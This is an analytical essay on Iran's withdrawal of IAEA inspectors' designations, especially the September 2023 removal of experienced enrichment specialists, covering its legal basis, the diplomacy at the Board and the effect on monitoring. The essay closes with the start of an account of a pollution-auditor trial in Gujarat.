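This was the closest the Agency came to using the limit on repeated refusal. In Arms Control Wonk's *Inspector Designations* (2010), the arms control specialist Andreas Persbo observes that Amano's wording closely resembled that of the safeguards agreement, and reads it as a warning. Persbo also argues that the Agency's staff must decide whether refusals impede inspections, because the state would never admit that they do, and a referral would be pointless if the Board had to decide first. Amano's wording was still slightly weaker than the agreement's. He wrote that Iran's objections "hampered" inspections, rather than "impeded"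 them, and he did not ask the Board to act.

The Board discussed the matter in September anyway. The US ambassador, Glyn Davies, argued that it warranted formal consideration, saying it was "unprecedented" for a state to ban inspectors "because they report accurately". France, Germany and Britain accused Iran of trying to intimidate the Agency. The Associated Press (2010) reported that some Western governments thought Iran might be in breach of its agreement by banning more than 40 inspectors in four years. The Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of 118 developing countries that includes Iran, replied that a state does not have to justify its objections.

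The Movement was right about the text, but that did not settle whether inspections had suffered. Iran's ambassador, Ali Asghar Soltanieh, had a better argument that they had not. He said Iran had accepted about 150 inspectors and usually only around 10 were inspecting at a time, so the Agency had plenty of others to send. But if only ten people work at once, and the same experienced inspectors go most often, losing two of them matters much more than two out of 150 suggests.

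Crail describes speeches at the meeting but mentions no decision. A former IAEA safeguards official told him that an arbitration tribunal would probably not find the removals unlawful, and that the Director General could only expose Iran's "bad faith" in his reports. Persbo doubted that Iran would comply even if the Board called on it to accept the Agency's inspectors. Iran had by then removed more than 40 inspectors without a formal referral, which suggests that the limit on repeated refusal was a weak deterrent.

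### Nationality, reputation and reports

Iran removed the 38 inspectors because of their nationality, Charlier because of his own conduct or reputation, and the two inspectors in 2010 because of what the Agency had reported. These reasons overlap a little, since Iran also accused the last two of leaking. Each reason for removal affects the remaining inspectors differently.

A French inspector in 2007 could have been scrupulously discreet and still have lost the assignment because of nationality, so the ban gave colleagues little reason to change how they worked. It put pressure on governments, which learned that voting for sanctions could lead Iran to bar inspectors of their nationality. It also gave the managers in Vienna who assign inspectors a reason not to let expertise on Iran build up among nationals of its main critics, even if those were the best people available.

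The Charlier case was harder for colleagues to interpret, because Iran never had to prove its accusation that he had passed on secrets. If that was Iran's real reason for excluding him, an honest inspector had nothing to fear, but if Iran objected to how hard he pressed his inquiries, the safest course was to press less. Colleagues could not tell which explanation was true, but they could see that he had lost the Iran file even though the Agency's side rejected the charges.

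The 2010 removal showed much more plainly that recording an awkward observation could end an inspector's work in Iran. Inspectors do not control what headquarters does with their notes, so their only sure protection is to censor themselves by writing down less. The threat of 3 June went further by making inspectors answerable for other people's leaks. Persbo concluded that Iran's objections had little to do with the two inspectors themselves and that its real aim was to make the Agency stop leaks of its reports. Iran targeted inspectors because they were the part of the Agency it could punish.

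### Whether the 2023 removal was unprecedented

Several features of the 2023 removal had precedents. In January 2007 Iran had withdrawn its acceptance of 38 working inspectors, far more than the several it removed in 2023. It had also targeted nationals of Western countries in retaliation for their governments' actions. It had removed people with long experience of its plants, and the Agency had complained about this in 2010. The word "unprecedented" was not new either, as Davies had used it in the 2010 debate.

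Iran's 2023 removal of inspectors was more concentrated than its 2007 removal. In 2007 Iran removed 38 people from a long list of designated inspectors. An Iranian diplomat quoted in Iran Watch's *Iran Bans 38 IAEA Inspectors from Nations in Support of UNSC Resolution* (2007) said that the Agency had proposed more than 200. Some of the 38 may have been specialists, but Iran had selected them by nationality. The 2023 removal took about a third of a small core group that, according to the IAEA statement, had "unique knowledge in enrichment technology". The Agency accordingly described the damage as less efficient use of resources in 2007, but as a "direct and severe" effect on its ability to inspect in 2023.

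Losing enrichment specialists mattered far more in 2023 than in 2007 because Iran's enrichment program had advanced. In mid-February 2007, the large plant at Natanz had two cascades running under vacuum but had not yet enriched any uranium, and the highest enrichment the Agency had found at the pilot plant was 4.2%. By 2023, Iran was enriching uranium to 60%.

The provocation in 2023 was also smaller. Iran was responding to binding sanctions in 2007, and in 2010 to a specific allegation in an Agency report, shortly after another round of sanctions. In 2023 it acted after Western governments criticised it in statements at the Board. Grossi's word therefore fairly describes the sudden loss of so many specialists over statements they had not made, but Iran had been using the same method since 2006.

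## The removal of experienced inspectors in September 2023

### The first withdrawal

The removals of 2023 began with the inspector who reported a change at Fordow. On 21 January, during an unannounced inspection there, the Agency found that Iran had connected the two cascades producing uranium enriched to 60% in a way that differed substantially from the design it had declared. That month inspectors also found particles at the site enriched to 83.7%. Iran blamed the inspector for the report of the new connection. Eslami told state media that Iran had written to the Agency about an inspector who "made a mistake and gave an incorrect report", according to RFE/RL. His spokesman, quoted in L'Orient Today's *Iran says UN watchdog inspector made centrifuge report error*, added that the inspector had since realised the error.

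In its September report on the enrichment plants, the IAEA still described the connection as substantially different from the declared design, and noted that Iran had supplied an updated design in February. It also accepted Iran's explanation for the particles and found no sign that Iran had collected any uranium enriched above 60%.

VOA's *Iran's Barring of Inspectors Is Serious Blow to IAEA's Work, Grossi Says* (2023), a Reuters story, quotes diplomats who identified the inspector who noticed the change as a Russian enrichment expert. They said Iran withdrew that person's designation later in the year, shortly before it removed the larger group. The Agency confirms only that Iran had recently removed one other experienced inspector. The withdrawal may have been retaliation for the finding, but it came months later, and the Agency has not reported what reason Iran gave, if any.

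In a report of 4 September, the IAEA (2023) complained that Iran was withdrawing designations from experienced inspectors and denying visas to officials who dealt with the country. It argued that this contradicted Grossi and Eslami's joint statement of 4 March, in which the two sides promised to work together "in a spirit of collaboration". The Board was due to meet a week after the report.

### What the four governments told the Board

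The Board met from 11 to 15 September. France spoke for itself, Germany, Britain and the United States, and Denmark spoke for 63 states, including those four. The German Federal Foreign Office's *Gemeinsame Erklärung und E3/US-Erklärung zu „NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran“* (2023) reprints both statements.

Most of the four governments' complaints were about older disputes. Iran had not explained why the Agency had found uranium particles at Turquzabad and Varamin, two places Iran had never declared as nuclear sites. The amount of natural uranium Iran had declared from a Tehran laboratory did not match what the Agency had measured. Iran also refused to give early notice of new nuclear plants, though the Agency considers this a legal duty. The four governments saw no progress on the March statement and repeated that the programme had no credible civilian justification.

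They commented only briefly on inspectors, saying that the withdrawal of designations and the visa refusals undermined the Agency's work and that the Board would watch the matter closely. They also objected to recent Iranian "attempts at intimidation" aimed at discouraging Board members from speaking. They warned that if Iran still failed to cooperate, the Board would have to consider further action, "including the possibility of a resolution". As an incentive, they said they would no longer consider further reports necessary if Iran settled the open questions.

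In *U.S. Statement*, the US ambassador, Holgate (2023), suggested that Iran might be retaliating against "specific individuals" for doing their jobs. She asked Grossi to tell the Board if Iran removed any more inspectors.

Eight states, including China and Russia, issued a statement backing Iran's position, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports No Progress on Iran Probe*. The Board adopted no resolution at the meeting, but Iranian media attributed the 63-state statement to the Board, which made the criticism look more official than it was.

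### The letter of 16 September

On Saturday 16 September, the day after the Board meeting ended, Grossi received a letter from Iran withdrawing the designation of "several" inspectors. That day, in *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran* (2023), Grossi said the inspectors had done essential work at the enrichment plants and that Iran had removed about a third of the core group. He acknowledged that the safeguards agreement "formally permitted" the step, but called it "disproportionate and unprecedented".

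The Agency did not disclose how many inspectors it had lost. One diplomat told Reuters there were eight, all French or German. If so, the core group had about 24 members before the letter. A diplomat quoted by Dawn (2023) said Iran had removed every French and German member of the inspection team, which by then had no American or British members. The Iranian news agency Tasnim also mentioned only those two nationalities in *IAEA Inspectors Whose Designation Was Withdrawn by Iran Are French, German*.

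Eslami gave a different account on 4 October, saying that the inspectors came from "three European countries" that had behaved harshly towards Iran. An official Iranian note of June 2025 also refers to three European states. He may have meant Britain, France and Germany, which usually act together on Iran, without checking whether the group included anyone British. Alternatively, Iran may have removed British inspectors who were designated but not part of the working team. The Russian expert is unlikely to account for the third country, since Russia had just supported Iran at the Board. No list of names or nationalities has been published, so the discrepancy remains unresolved.

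Eslami also claimed that the inspectors had not visited Iran for several years, according to Iran Daily's *IAEA inspectors expelled over their countries’ hostile stances*. If so, the Agency would have lost little. But a senior diplomat told Reuters that the inspectors had been inspecting the plants for years, and Grossi kept asking for them back, which would make little sense if he had stopped sending them.

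Iran's Foreign Ministry spokesman, Nasser Kanaani, publicly blamed the withdrawals on the United States, Britain, France and Germany, which he said had abused the Board "for their own political purposes", according to Press TV's *US, E3 misused IAEA to achieve own political objectives* (2023). He cited Article 9 as the legal basis for the withdrawals. Iran Daily presented them as a response in kind and compared them with Iran's removal of Agency cameras in June 2022, after an earlier Board resolution.

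The choice of nationalities fits this explanation. Sixty-three states had criticised Iran, including Japan, Canada and most of Europe, yet by most accounts Iran removed only French and German inspectors. France and Germany were two of the four governments that had threatened a resolution, and the inspection team had no one from the other two.

Iran's escalation was selective at the time. Axios' *IAEA* (2023) describes an effort by Tehran and Washington to carry out understandings on a prisoner exchange and on reducing nuclear and regional tensions. The United States had just cleared the way for the transfer of $6 billion in frozen Iranian funds. Since June, Iran had also cut its production of uranium enriched to 60% by about two-thirds. Tehran may have seen removing inspectors as a way to punish the European governments without reversing that slowdown.

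The European Union called for the inspectors' return the next day, according to DW's *EU calls on Iran for immediate return of nuclear inspectors* (2023). On 19 September the four governments demanded that Iran reverse the withdrawals immediately, according to the German Federal Foreign Office's *Joint Statement on Iran’s De-Designation of Experienced IAEA Inspectors* (2023). They announced no countermeasure but said they would respond "based on further reporting from the Director General", Grossi.

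### The letters between Grossi and Eslami

Grossi raised the withdrawals with Eslami in Vienna on 25 September, then set out his objections in a letter dated 31 October. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2023) summarises the letter and Eslami's reply. Grossi accepted that Iran had a right to object to inspectors. But he objected that suddenly withdrawing designations Iran had already agreed to harmed the Agency's ability to inspect and risked "impeding the conduct of inspections" in the sense of Article 9(a)(iii), the clause on repeated refusal. He asked Eslami to reconsider and let the inspectors continue.

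Eslami's answer arrived on 15 November, the date of Grossi's next report to the Board. He insisted that Iran had acted within its rights and wrote that the Agency's claim about impeding inspections "is not compelling and lacks any legal basis". But he also said he was "exploring possibilities to address the request".

A week later Iran explained its position at greater length in a note to the Agency's members, *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2023). Iran wrote that its use of its right had not affected inspections, directly or indirectly. It added that the list of designated inspectors still had 119 names and that on 30 October it had approved eight new inspectors whom the Agency had proposed. That was the day before Grossi wrote his letter. Press reports also put the number of inspectors Iran had removed at eight, but the note does not make clear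 whether the Agency had proposed the new inspectors as replacements.

Both sides also relied on the March joint statement. Grossi stressed its promise of collaboration, while Iran pointed out that the same sentence promised respect for Iran's rights under the safeguards agreement. The statement does not help either side much, since it does not specify what should happen when Iran uses one of those rights in an uncooperative way.

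Iran could object at any time, as Eslami said, but he was wrong that Grossi's warning had no legal basis. Article 9(a)(iii) covers the case Grossi described, in which a state is free to make each objection but the objections together obstruct inspections. Eslami could have argued more convincingly that the clause did not yet apply. Iran had removed one inspector and then a group, and had just accepted eight others, so in November 2023 it could reasonably deny that this amounted to "repeated refusal".

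The claim that the removals had no effect at all is much harder to defend, because the figure of 119 counts everyone Iran would admit, regardless of how well they knew its enrichment plants.

In his letter, Grossi stated as fact that the Agency's ability to inspect had been harmed, but he described the impeding of inspections only as a risk. He still went further than Yukiya Amano had in 2010, because he cited the clause and used its verb, "impede". But by calling it a risk, he avoided saying that the condition for a referral had been met, which would have raised the question of why he was not making one.

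### Whether inspectors answer for their governments

In his November report, Grossi objected to Iran's reasoning as well as to the loss of expertise. He called it "extreme and unjustified" to link the withdrawal of inspectors to statements by the governments of their countries. In his view, this made the Agency's technical work depend on how Iran interpreted the political views of other states. He called the stance unprecedented, although Iran had also singled out inspectors by nationality in January 2007.

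The principle behind his complaint is sound. Inspectors work for the Agency, and its Statute forbids them to take instructions from governments. A German inspector has no more control over what Germany says at the Board than any other German citizen. Tying inspectors' assignments to what their governments say puts the same pressure on those governments as Iran's 2007 ban did.

Iran replied in *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), a note of 3 June 2025 that the Agency published as INFCIRC/1297. Iran said it had withdrawn the designations "in response to the political action of the three European states". It argued that it could not reasonably be expected to have full confidence in inspectors from those states, and that removing them was its sovereign right. It also said that 125 inspectors were still working on Iran, that those removed were a mere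 handful, and that it was ready to accept new designations.

The argument about confidence deserves some weight. The Agency has to tell a state each candidate's nationality, so the procedure's drafters must have expected some governments to consider nationality. Iran had also told the Agency that Israel was trying to sabotage its programme and had assassinated its scientists, and a government in that position will worry about who enters its plants.

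But distrust does not explain the timing. The European governments had backed a resolution against Iran in June 2022, and Iran responded by removing cameras but apparently left these inspectors in place for another 15 months. Iran has not pointed to anything the inspectors did in September 2023 that made them less trustworthy. Distrust of three European states also does not explain why Iran removed the Russian expert.

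### Good faith and an unconditional right

Iran's strongest legal point is that Article 9 sets no conditions on its right to object. The general duty to perform treaties in good faith may still limit how Iran can use that right.

International courts have applied the duty of good faith to very broad powers. In 2008 the International Court of Justice decided a dispute between Djibouti and France over a legal assistance treaty, which allowed a state to refuse a request if it considered that compliance might harm its security or other essential interests. The court held that France had considerable discretion to refuse but had to use it in good faith. Unlike that treaty, Article 9 doesn't list acceptable grounds for refusal, so a tribunal judging Iran would first have to work out what the right to object was for.

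States wanted the right to reject inspectors mainly to protect against spying and leaks, and it is hard to see how punishing an inspector's government for a speech serves that purpose. A state that used the right this way would arguably be abusing it, even though it followed the correct procedure.

Iran stated its motive, first through Kanaani and then in its note of June 2025. Motive is usually the hardest part of such a case to prove, so these statements make the Agency's case stronger than it would have been if Iran had sent the letter without explanation.

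The effect on inspections would be harder to establish. Iran's 2025 note quotes the Agency's figures for 2024, which show 493 inspections and 1,260 days of inspectors' work in Iran, and its conclusion that Iran's declared nuclear material had remained in peaceful use that year. A tribunal might ask how Iran could have defeated the purpose of an agreement under which the Agency was still inspecting so often and could reach that conclusion. The Agency could answer that it had reached it with less assurance, but it would have to explain in some detail what the missing inspectors would have added.

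Good faith probably limits Iran's right to withdraw designations, but a tribunal might well require evidence of serious harm as well as a bad motive before finding a breach. The Agency had good evidence of the motive but had given only a general account of the harm, and it does not appear to have taken the dispute to arbitration.

### The Board's call for reversal

The four governments raised the withdrawals again at the Board on 23 November 2023. In the German Federal Foreign Office's *E3/US-Erklärung zu „NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran“ anlässlich der IAEO-Gouverneursratssitzung, November 2023* (2023), they urged Iran to "promptly re-designate these inspectors" and warned of further resolutions. The Board adopted none at that meeting. Whatever possibilities Eslami was exploring, he made no public concession. In December he again defended Iran's right to accept or reject inspectors, according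 to Iran International.

Grossi travelled to Iran in early May 2024 with proposals for reviving the March 2023 statement. Follow-up talks planned for later that month did not take place. On 5 June the Board passed a resolution that Britain, France and Germany had drafted. World Nuclear News' *IAEA calls for Iran's 'unambiguous' cooperation* gives the vote as 20 in favour, two against (China and Russia) and 12 abstentions.

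In its resolution (IAEA, 2024), the Board called on Iran to reverse its withdrawal of the experienced inspectors' designations, a step it described as "essential to fully allow the Agency to conduct its verification activities". Article 18 lets the Board demand action that is both "essential and urgent". The Board used that full phrase for the unexplained uranium particles but only "essential" for the inspectors, so it did not clearly use its strongest power to demand their return.

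Iran refused the next day, nearly nine months after the withdrawals. Eslami wrote to Grossi that after "careful and in depth consideration" Iran's position was unchanged and "will remain as it is", according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2024). On the same day the Iranian Foreign Ministry (2024) condemned the resolution as politically motivated. The resolution was the Board's first formal call for Iran to reverse the withdrawals.

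### The offer of four inspectors

Prospects improved briefly in November 2024. Grossi met President Masoud Pezeshkian and other senior officials in Tehran on 14 November, a week before the Board was to vote on another resolution. Iran agreed to consider accepting four additional experienced inspectors. The two sides also discussed stopping the growth of Iran's stockpile of uranium enriched to 60%, and on 16 November the Agency confirmed that Iran had begun preparing to do so at Fordow and Natanz.

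Iran's offer on inspectors was modest. It promised only to consider the four, which Article 85 already obliged it to do with any inspector the Agency proposed. None of the four was among the inspectors it had removed, who numbered twice as many by the press count. Grossi nevertheless welcomed the decision in his report to the Board. He had spent a year asking for the original inspectors, and four experienced people would have been a real gain for inspections at the enrichment plants.

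On 21 November the Board adopted its resolution, repeating that Iran urgently had to resolve the questions about undeclared sites and asking Grossi for a comprehensive assessment of any undeclared nuclear material. Iran then returned production of uranium enriched to 60% to the previous rate and, in early December, raised it sharply at Fordow.

The Agency formally proposed the four inspectors on 12 December and Iran rejected them on 16 December, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Iran attributed the refusal to a vote in Vienna. Its letter referred to "developments that took place compromising the joint efforts" of the two sides before the Board meeting. Grossi's report mentions no objection to the four as individuals.

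In the same month, Iran agreed to let the Agency inspect Fordow more often and more intensively because production there had increased, but it refused four inspectors who were especially well qualified to do this work. This suggests that Iran cared at least as much about which inspectors came as about how often they came.

Iran later blamed the European governments and the United States for ignoring the results of Grossi's visit. The complaint has some merit, since the resolution came a week after Iran had made two concessions, and Iran reversed both within a month. The sponsors could reply that they would have given up a resolution about unexplained nuclear material for a promise to consider four inspectors. They had also been waiting since March 2023 for Iran to carry out earlier promises. Iran had never committed to accepting the four, so it is impossible to tell whether it would have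 done so without the resolution.

By this stage both sides were treating designations as something to trade. Iran withdrew them after one round of criticism, offered to consider a few before the next vote and refused them when the vote went against it. The Agency had first demanded the return of all the inspectors but now welcomed Iran's willingness to consider half as many others. Iran could therefore take away something the Agency needed, with little loss to itself, and ask for political restraint in return for giving part of it back. It could also repeat the process, because it needed only a letter to remove any inspector it had accepted.

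### Whether Grossi referred the refusals to the Board

Grossi appears never to have made a formal referral under Article 9. He informed the Board of the withdrawals, condemned them and described his correspondence with Eslami. But he did not refer the matter for "appropriate action" in his reports of November 2023, November 2024 or February 2025, each of which ends with a standard promise to continue reporting.

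Grossi's November 2023 report cited the relevant clause of Article 9 only when summarising his letter to Eslami, where it served as a warning to Iran. He did not tell the Board that Iran's refusals met the clause's test or ask it to act on them. One could still argue that he made a referral in substance, because Article 9 does not prescribe any form of words, the report did cite the clause, and the Board later called for the inspectors' return. But the Board can pass a resolution without a referral, so its June 2024 call does not show that it had received one.

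The case for a referral became stronger over time. By the end of 2024 Iran had removed the Russian expert and the larger group, rejected requests to reverse the decision and turned down four new candidates. Turning down the candidates was a refusal even on the narrowest reading of the clause. The test under the clause is whether the refusals would impede inspections. Iran's best defence was that it had accepted other inspectors in the meantime, but they were less experienced, so accepting them does not settle whether inspections would be impeded.

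Grossi has not publicly explained his decision, but there are plausible reasons for it. He was still negotiating with Tehran for most of this period and had some hope of getting experienced inspectors back. A referral would have given the Board no definite new power, since the Board could already call on Iran to change course. He might also have expected a divided vote, because 14 of the 34 members voting or abstaining in June 2024 had not supported the resolution. But a referral would have put on record that the Agency considered its inspections impeded. Without one, Iran could continue to describe the removals as the ordinary use of a right.

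The Board eventually acted against Iran on other grounds in June 2025, when it found the country in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. In September 2026, Farrey spoke for the same four governments and proposed a resolution to complete the procedure that follows such a finding (*Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, 2026). Her statement covers undeclared material, missing design information and the Agency's lack of access to any declared nuclear facility since June, but it does not mention the inspectors Iran removed in 2023.

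## What monitoring loses when the inspected state chooses the inspectors

Iran could call the 2023 removals minor and Grossi could call them severe without either misstating a number, because they measured the removals against different totals. According to press reports, Iran removed eight inspectors in September and one shortly before. Those nine were a small share of the inspectors Iran had agreed to admit, about a third of the group the Agency relied on most, and possibly almost all the enrichment experts on its Iran team.

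### Nine inspectors out of how many?

The figure of eight comes from press reports. A diplomat gave it to Reuters, whose story VOA carried, and AFP's *Iran's inspector exclusion 'extreme, unjustified'* (2023) has the same number. If the third of the core group that Grossi mentioned was only these eight, the group had about 24 members, or about 27 if he also counted the expert Iran had removed earlier. He was rounding, so either total could be off by a few people.

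The size of the full list is better documented. Iran's Permanent Mission counted 119 names in November 2023. Adding back the nine gives 128, or 120 if the 119 already included the eight newly approved inspectors. The IAEA's report that month lists the 2015 deal's target of 130 to 150 inspectors as last verified in September 2023, which suggests that the list had at least 130 names until then. The nine made up between 6 and 7.5% of the list on any of these figures. A year later the IAEA counted 116 designated inspectors.

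| Group | Size before the removals | Share removed | Basis for the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone designated for Iran | 120 to 150 | 6 to 7.5% | Iranian and IAEA figures |
| Core group | About 27 | About a third | Grossi's fraction and the press count |
| Enrichment experts on the Iran team | About 10 | About 90% | One anonymous diplomat |

The last row is the least certain. The diplomat told Reuters that losing the eight had left one enrichment expert on the team, and the percentage assumes that all nine were enrichment experts, as Grossi's statement implies. If that is right, nearly all of the roughly 16 to 18 remaining members of the core group specialised in something else, such as reactors or accounting.

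Iranian officials preferred the longest list, as they had in 2010. But inspectors worked a combined 1,260 days in Iran in 2024, which would be only about 11 days each if the Agency had divided the work equally among 116 people. It more likely relied on a smaller group who went regularly.

Replacements were also scarce. A senior diplomat told Reuters that probably fewer than five other experts with the necessary knowledge were available, because few countries have them and those countries are reluctant to let them go. France, Germany, Russia, Britain and the United States all enrich uranium commercially, but the inspection team already had nobody from Britain or the United States. A state that removes inspectors by nationality can therefore exhaust the supply of enrichment experts without considering any inspector's record.

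### What an enrichment specialist notices

The Russian expert who spotted a change at Fordow in January 2023 shows what such a person adds. Two months earlier, Iran had declared that it would connect two cascades of 166 advanced centrifuges each and use them to enrich uranium from 5% to 60%. Inspectors checked the arrangement on 22 November and then began to visit more often. They made an unannounced inspection on 16 January. Later that day, the IAEA told its Board on 1 February, Iran changed how the cascades were connected. The expert spotted the change at the next unannounced inspection, on 21 January.

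Almost everything that a routine check measures had stayed the same. The same two cascades were still enriching 5% feed to 60%. But according to the IAEA's report of 28 February, the final product had previously come from the cascade with ordinary pipework and now came from the other, which Iran had modified so that it could change the configuration more easily. An inspector who counted centrifuges and weighed cylinders would probably have found nothing wrong. Someone had to follow the pipes and know how they had run before to see the change.

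The inspector also had to question the operator's explanation. Iran wrote in a note, which appears in French as the IAEA's *Communication datée du 6 février 2023 reçue de la mission permanente* (2023), that the operator had explained in detail how the design documents already allowed the two cascades to run either separately or together. By Iran's account, this way of operating was not new. Iran and the Agency may both have described the documents correctly, since the documents provided for connected cascades but apparently not for connecting them in this way. An inspector new to the plant could easily have accepted the staff's assurance that the documents covered the connection.

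The more alarming discovery at Fordow depended less on a trained eye, because no inspector could have seen the enrichment level. On 22 January, during a monthly check, inspectors took samples where the plant draws off its product, and a laboratory found uranium particles enriched to 83.7%. Reuters attributed the spike to the new connection. Iran suggested that it came from fluctuations when the plant started making 60% uranium in November 2022, or while a feed cylinder was being replaced.

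But sampling was slow, and the results depended on where inspectors took the sample. The Agency did not mention the particles in its report of 1 February, and Iran's written explanation is dated 20 February, so the result probably took between ten days and four weeks. On 26 February inspectors sampled the cylinder that had been collecting Fordow's product since November. It held uranium enriched to no more than 60%, because any gas that had briefly gone higher had mixed with the rest, so inspectors would have missed the spike if they had sampled only the cylinder.

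Instruments could do some of the inspectors' work. In June 2022 the Agency had to remove 27 cameras and a device that continuously measured enrichment, but these would probably not have shown a change in Fordow's pipes, because the device was at the large Natanz plant and many of the cameras watched centrifuge production or storage. In spring 2023, according to the IAEA, Iran let the Agency install new monitoring equipment at two enrichment plants. Inspectors therefore had more help there by the time Iran withdrew designations that September. But an instrument measures one thing at one point, and an operator who knows where it is can make changes somewhere else.

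The Agency could not train a substitute quickly, since a recruit hired the day after Iran's letter would have needed until late 2024 or early 2025 to complete the usual training and mentoring. Even then, the recruit would have lacked the familiarity with the halls that the removed inspectors had gained over years of visits. The Agency could reduce this loss by having the removed inspectors brief their successors in Vienna with drawings and photographs. The safeguards agreement does not forbid this, although in 2007 Iran demanded that Chris Charlier see no reports on the country. But because a withdrawal takes effect at once, the old and new inspectors could not walk through the plant together.

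### The odds of missing a change

A small calculation shows how a difference in skill builds up over several visits. Suppose that a specialist has a 60% chance of spotting an undeclared change on any one visit and a newcomer has a 30% chance. Both rates are invented, because there are no published figures for real inspectors. Suppose also that visits are independent, meaning that a person who missed the change last time is no more likely to miss it next time. If p is the chance of spotting the change on one visit, the chance of missing it on all of n visits is

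(1 − p)ⁿ

The probability of missing the change on all three visits is 0.4³, or about 6%, for the specialist and 0.7³, or about 34%, for the newcomer.

More visits can make up for less skill, but on these numbers a newcomer needs eight visits to do as well as a specialist does in three. The extra visits to Fordow that Iran allowed in December 2024 were therefore a real concession, but it would have taken a great many to make up for the four experienced inspectors Iran refused that month.

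Assuming that visits are independent overstates how well newcomers detect changes, because someone who does not recognise a suspicious pipe on one visit will probably not recognise it on the next. Suppose instead that newcomers spot half of all changes as well as specialists do and cannot recognise the other half at all. Their average detection rate is still 30% a visit, but their chance of missing a change over three visits rises to 53%, and it never falls below 50% however often they return. In that case, only someone with the missing knowledge can detect the changes that newcomers cannot recognise.

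The time available also limits how much repeated inspections can help. In *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report*, Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso (2024) estimated that Iran could make its first 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium, which they take as enough for one bomb, in a week or less. The two unannounced inspections at Fordow in January 2023 were five days apart, and at that pace inspectors would visit only once or twice in a week. On a single visit, the specialist in the example misses the change 40% of the time and the newcomer misses it 70% of the time.

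An open dash for a bomb would probably be an obvious change, though. Iran would have to take cylinders of 60% enriched uranium out of storage, and any inspector can count cylinders. Iran might also keep inspectors waiting outside, and Albright and colleagues consider delayed access the main obstacle to prompt detection. Specialists are more useful earlier, when an operator is trying out a new arrangement of pipes that could pass for maintenance.

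### Whether inspections got worse

Grossi told reporters on 22 November 2023 that the removals were a "very serious blow" to the Agency's ability to inspect. A year later Albright and colleagues concluded that the removals were still seriously affecting efforts to verify Iran's enrichment. But they were largely repeating the Agency's own assessment, and neither they nor the Agency identified a specific check that inspectors had missed or done badly.

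The Agency's reports from after the removals are detailed. Between 21 October and 8 November 2023, inspectors visited all three enrichment plants. At the large Natanz plant, they established that 51 cascades were running and identified the type of centrifuge in each. At the pilot plant, they listed the machines on the research lines, down to single centrifuges under test. By 28 October they had verified all the 60% enriched uranium hexafluoride that Iran had produced: 63.3 kg at Fordow since November 2022 and 145.7 kg at the pilot plant since April 2021. The Agency's February 2023 report, written when it still had its full team, covered the same subjects in about the same detail.

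The Agency continued its verification, and by late October 2024 inspectors had verified all 346.8 kg of uranium enriched to 60% that the two plants had produced. The Agency could not give an exact daily figure for Iran's total stock of enriched uranium, but that problem dated from February 2021, when Iran stopped letting it measure the material still inside the machines.

This is good evidence that the removals did not cripple inspections. The Agency kept track of the most dangerous material at least until the war of June 2025. Its routine work evidently survived the loss of a third of its core group, as one would expect if much of that work follows a written procedure.

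The figures show how well inspectors confirmed what Iran had declared, but they are much weaker evidence that nothing was lost. Specialists are most valuable for finding things Iran has not declared, and a report cannot list changes that inspectors overlooked. The Agency's reports of November 2023 and November 2024 mention no new undeclared change to the cascades. Iran may not have made one, or the remaining inspectors may have missed it.

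In February 2023 the Agency cited the discoveries at Fordow as proof that it could detect and report such changes "in a timely manner". Within the year it had lost the person who made one of those discoveries and, by the diplomat's count, nearly everyone with similar knowledge, so its ability to detect such changes very likely declined. The size of the decline is unknown, and both sides had reasons to misjudge it, since the Agency wanted its inspectors back and Iran wanted to show that it had done no harm.

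### Inspectors who might write less

Removals can also make the remaining inspectors less candid. After Iran barred two inspectors over an Agency report in 2010, their colleagues had a reason to write down less. In 2023, Iranian officials quickly blamed an individual for the Fordow finding.

Inspectors could usually censor themselves in this way without lying. They constantly make small decisions, such as whether to record an odd pipe as a discrepancy or ask about it informally, and whether to insist on a second look today or wait until the next visit. The gentler choice is often reasonable, and an inspector may make it every time without noticing.

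Inspectors who report less candidly can weaken monitoring as much as inspectors who are less skilled. If the specialist in the earlier example still spots a change on 60% of visits but reports only half of what he sees, the Agency learns of it on 30% of visits, the same rate as with a newcomer who reports everything.

There appears to be no direct public evidence that this has happened at the IAEA, such as an inspector's testimony, a leaked draft or an internal audit. The Fordow case suggests the opposite, because the inspector reported the change despite the 2010 precedent. The Agency wrote to Iran two days after the inspection and told the Board nine days after that.

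Inspectors also have some protection from pressure. The Agency pays them, and one whom Iran rejects can work on another country, as Charlier did. They cannot alter a laboratory's findings once they have sent in a sample, and headquarters writes the reports to the Board. These arrangements probably prevent the worst abuses, but they offer less protection for a finding like the one at Fordow, which began with one inspector's judgement about a pipe. One honest report is also little evidence of how often inspectors leave things out, because omissions are not recorded.

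Removals can weaken a team even if every inspector is honest. Suppose a team is half specialists and half newcomers, with the same invented detection rates as before. Each member has one chance to spot an undeclared change, and the state removes everyone who reports it. That leaves 40% of the specialists and 70% of the newcomers, so specialists now make up 36% of the team. After a second round, they make up 25%. The state does not need to know in advance which inspectors are good, because their findings reveal it. Iran has not gone nearly that far. It says it chose the September group because of what their governments had done, and only the removal of the Russian expert might fit this pattern.

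### A trial with pollution auditors in Gujarat

To learn whether inspectors are slanting their reports, someone has to repeat their measurements and compare the results. Researchers did this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories that may pollute heavily must submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year and sent the report to both the factory and the state regulator.

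The regulator certified audit teams, could strike off any that filed false reports, and did not let a firm audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Even so, many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported. Plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) estimated in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in their sample, cost about 40,000.

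The two-year trial began in 2009 and covered all 473 plants subject to these audits in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly chose about half of the plants for a different system. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat measurements earned more. The other plants continued to hire their own auditors, and towards the end of the trial the engineers repeated some of those auditors' readings too.

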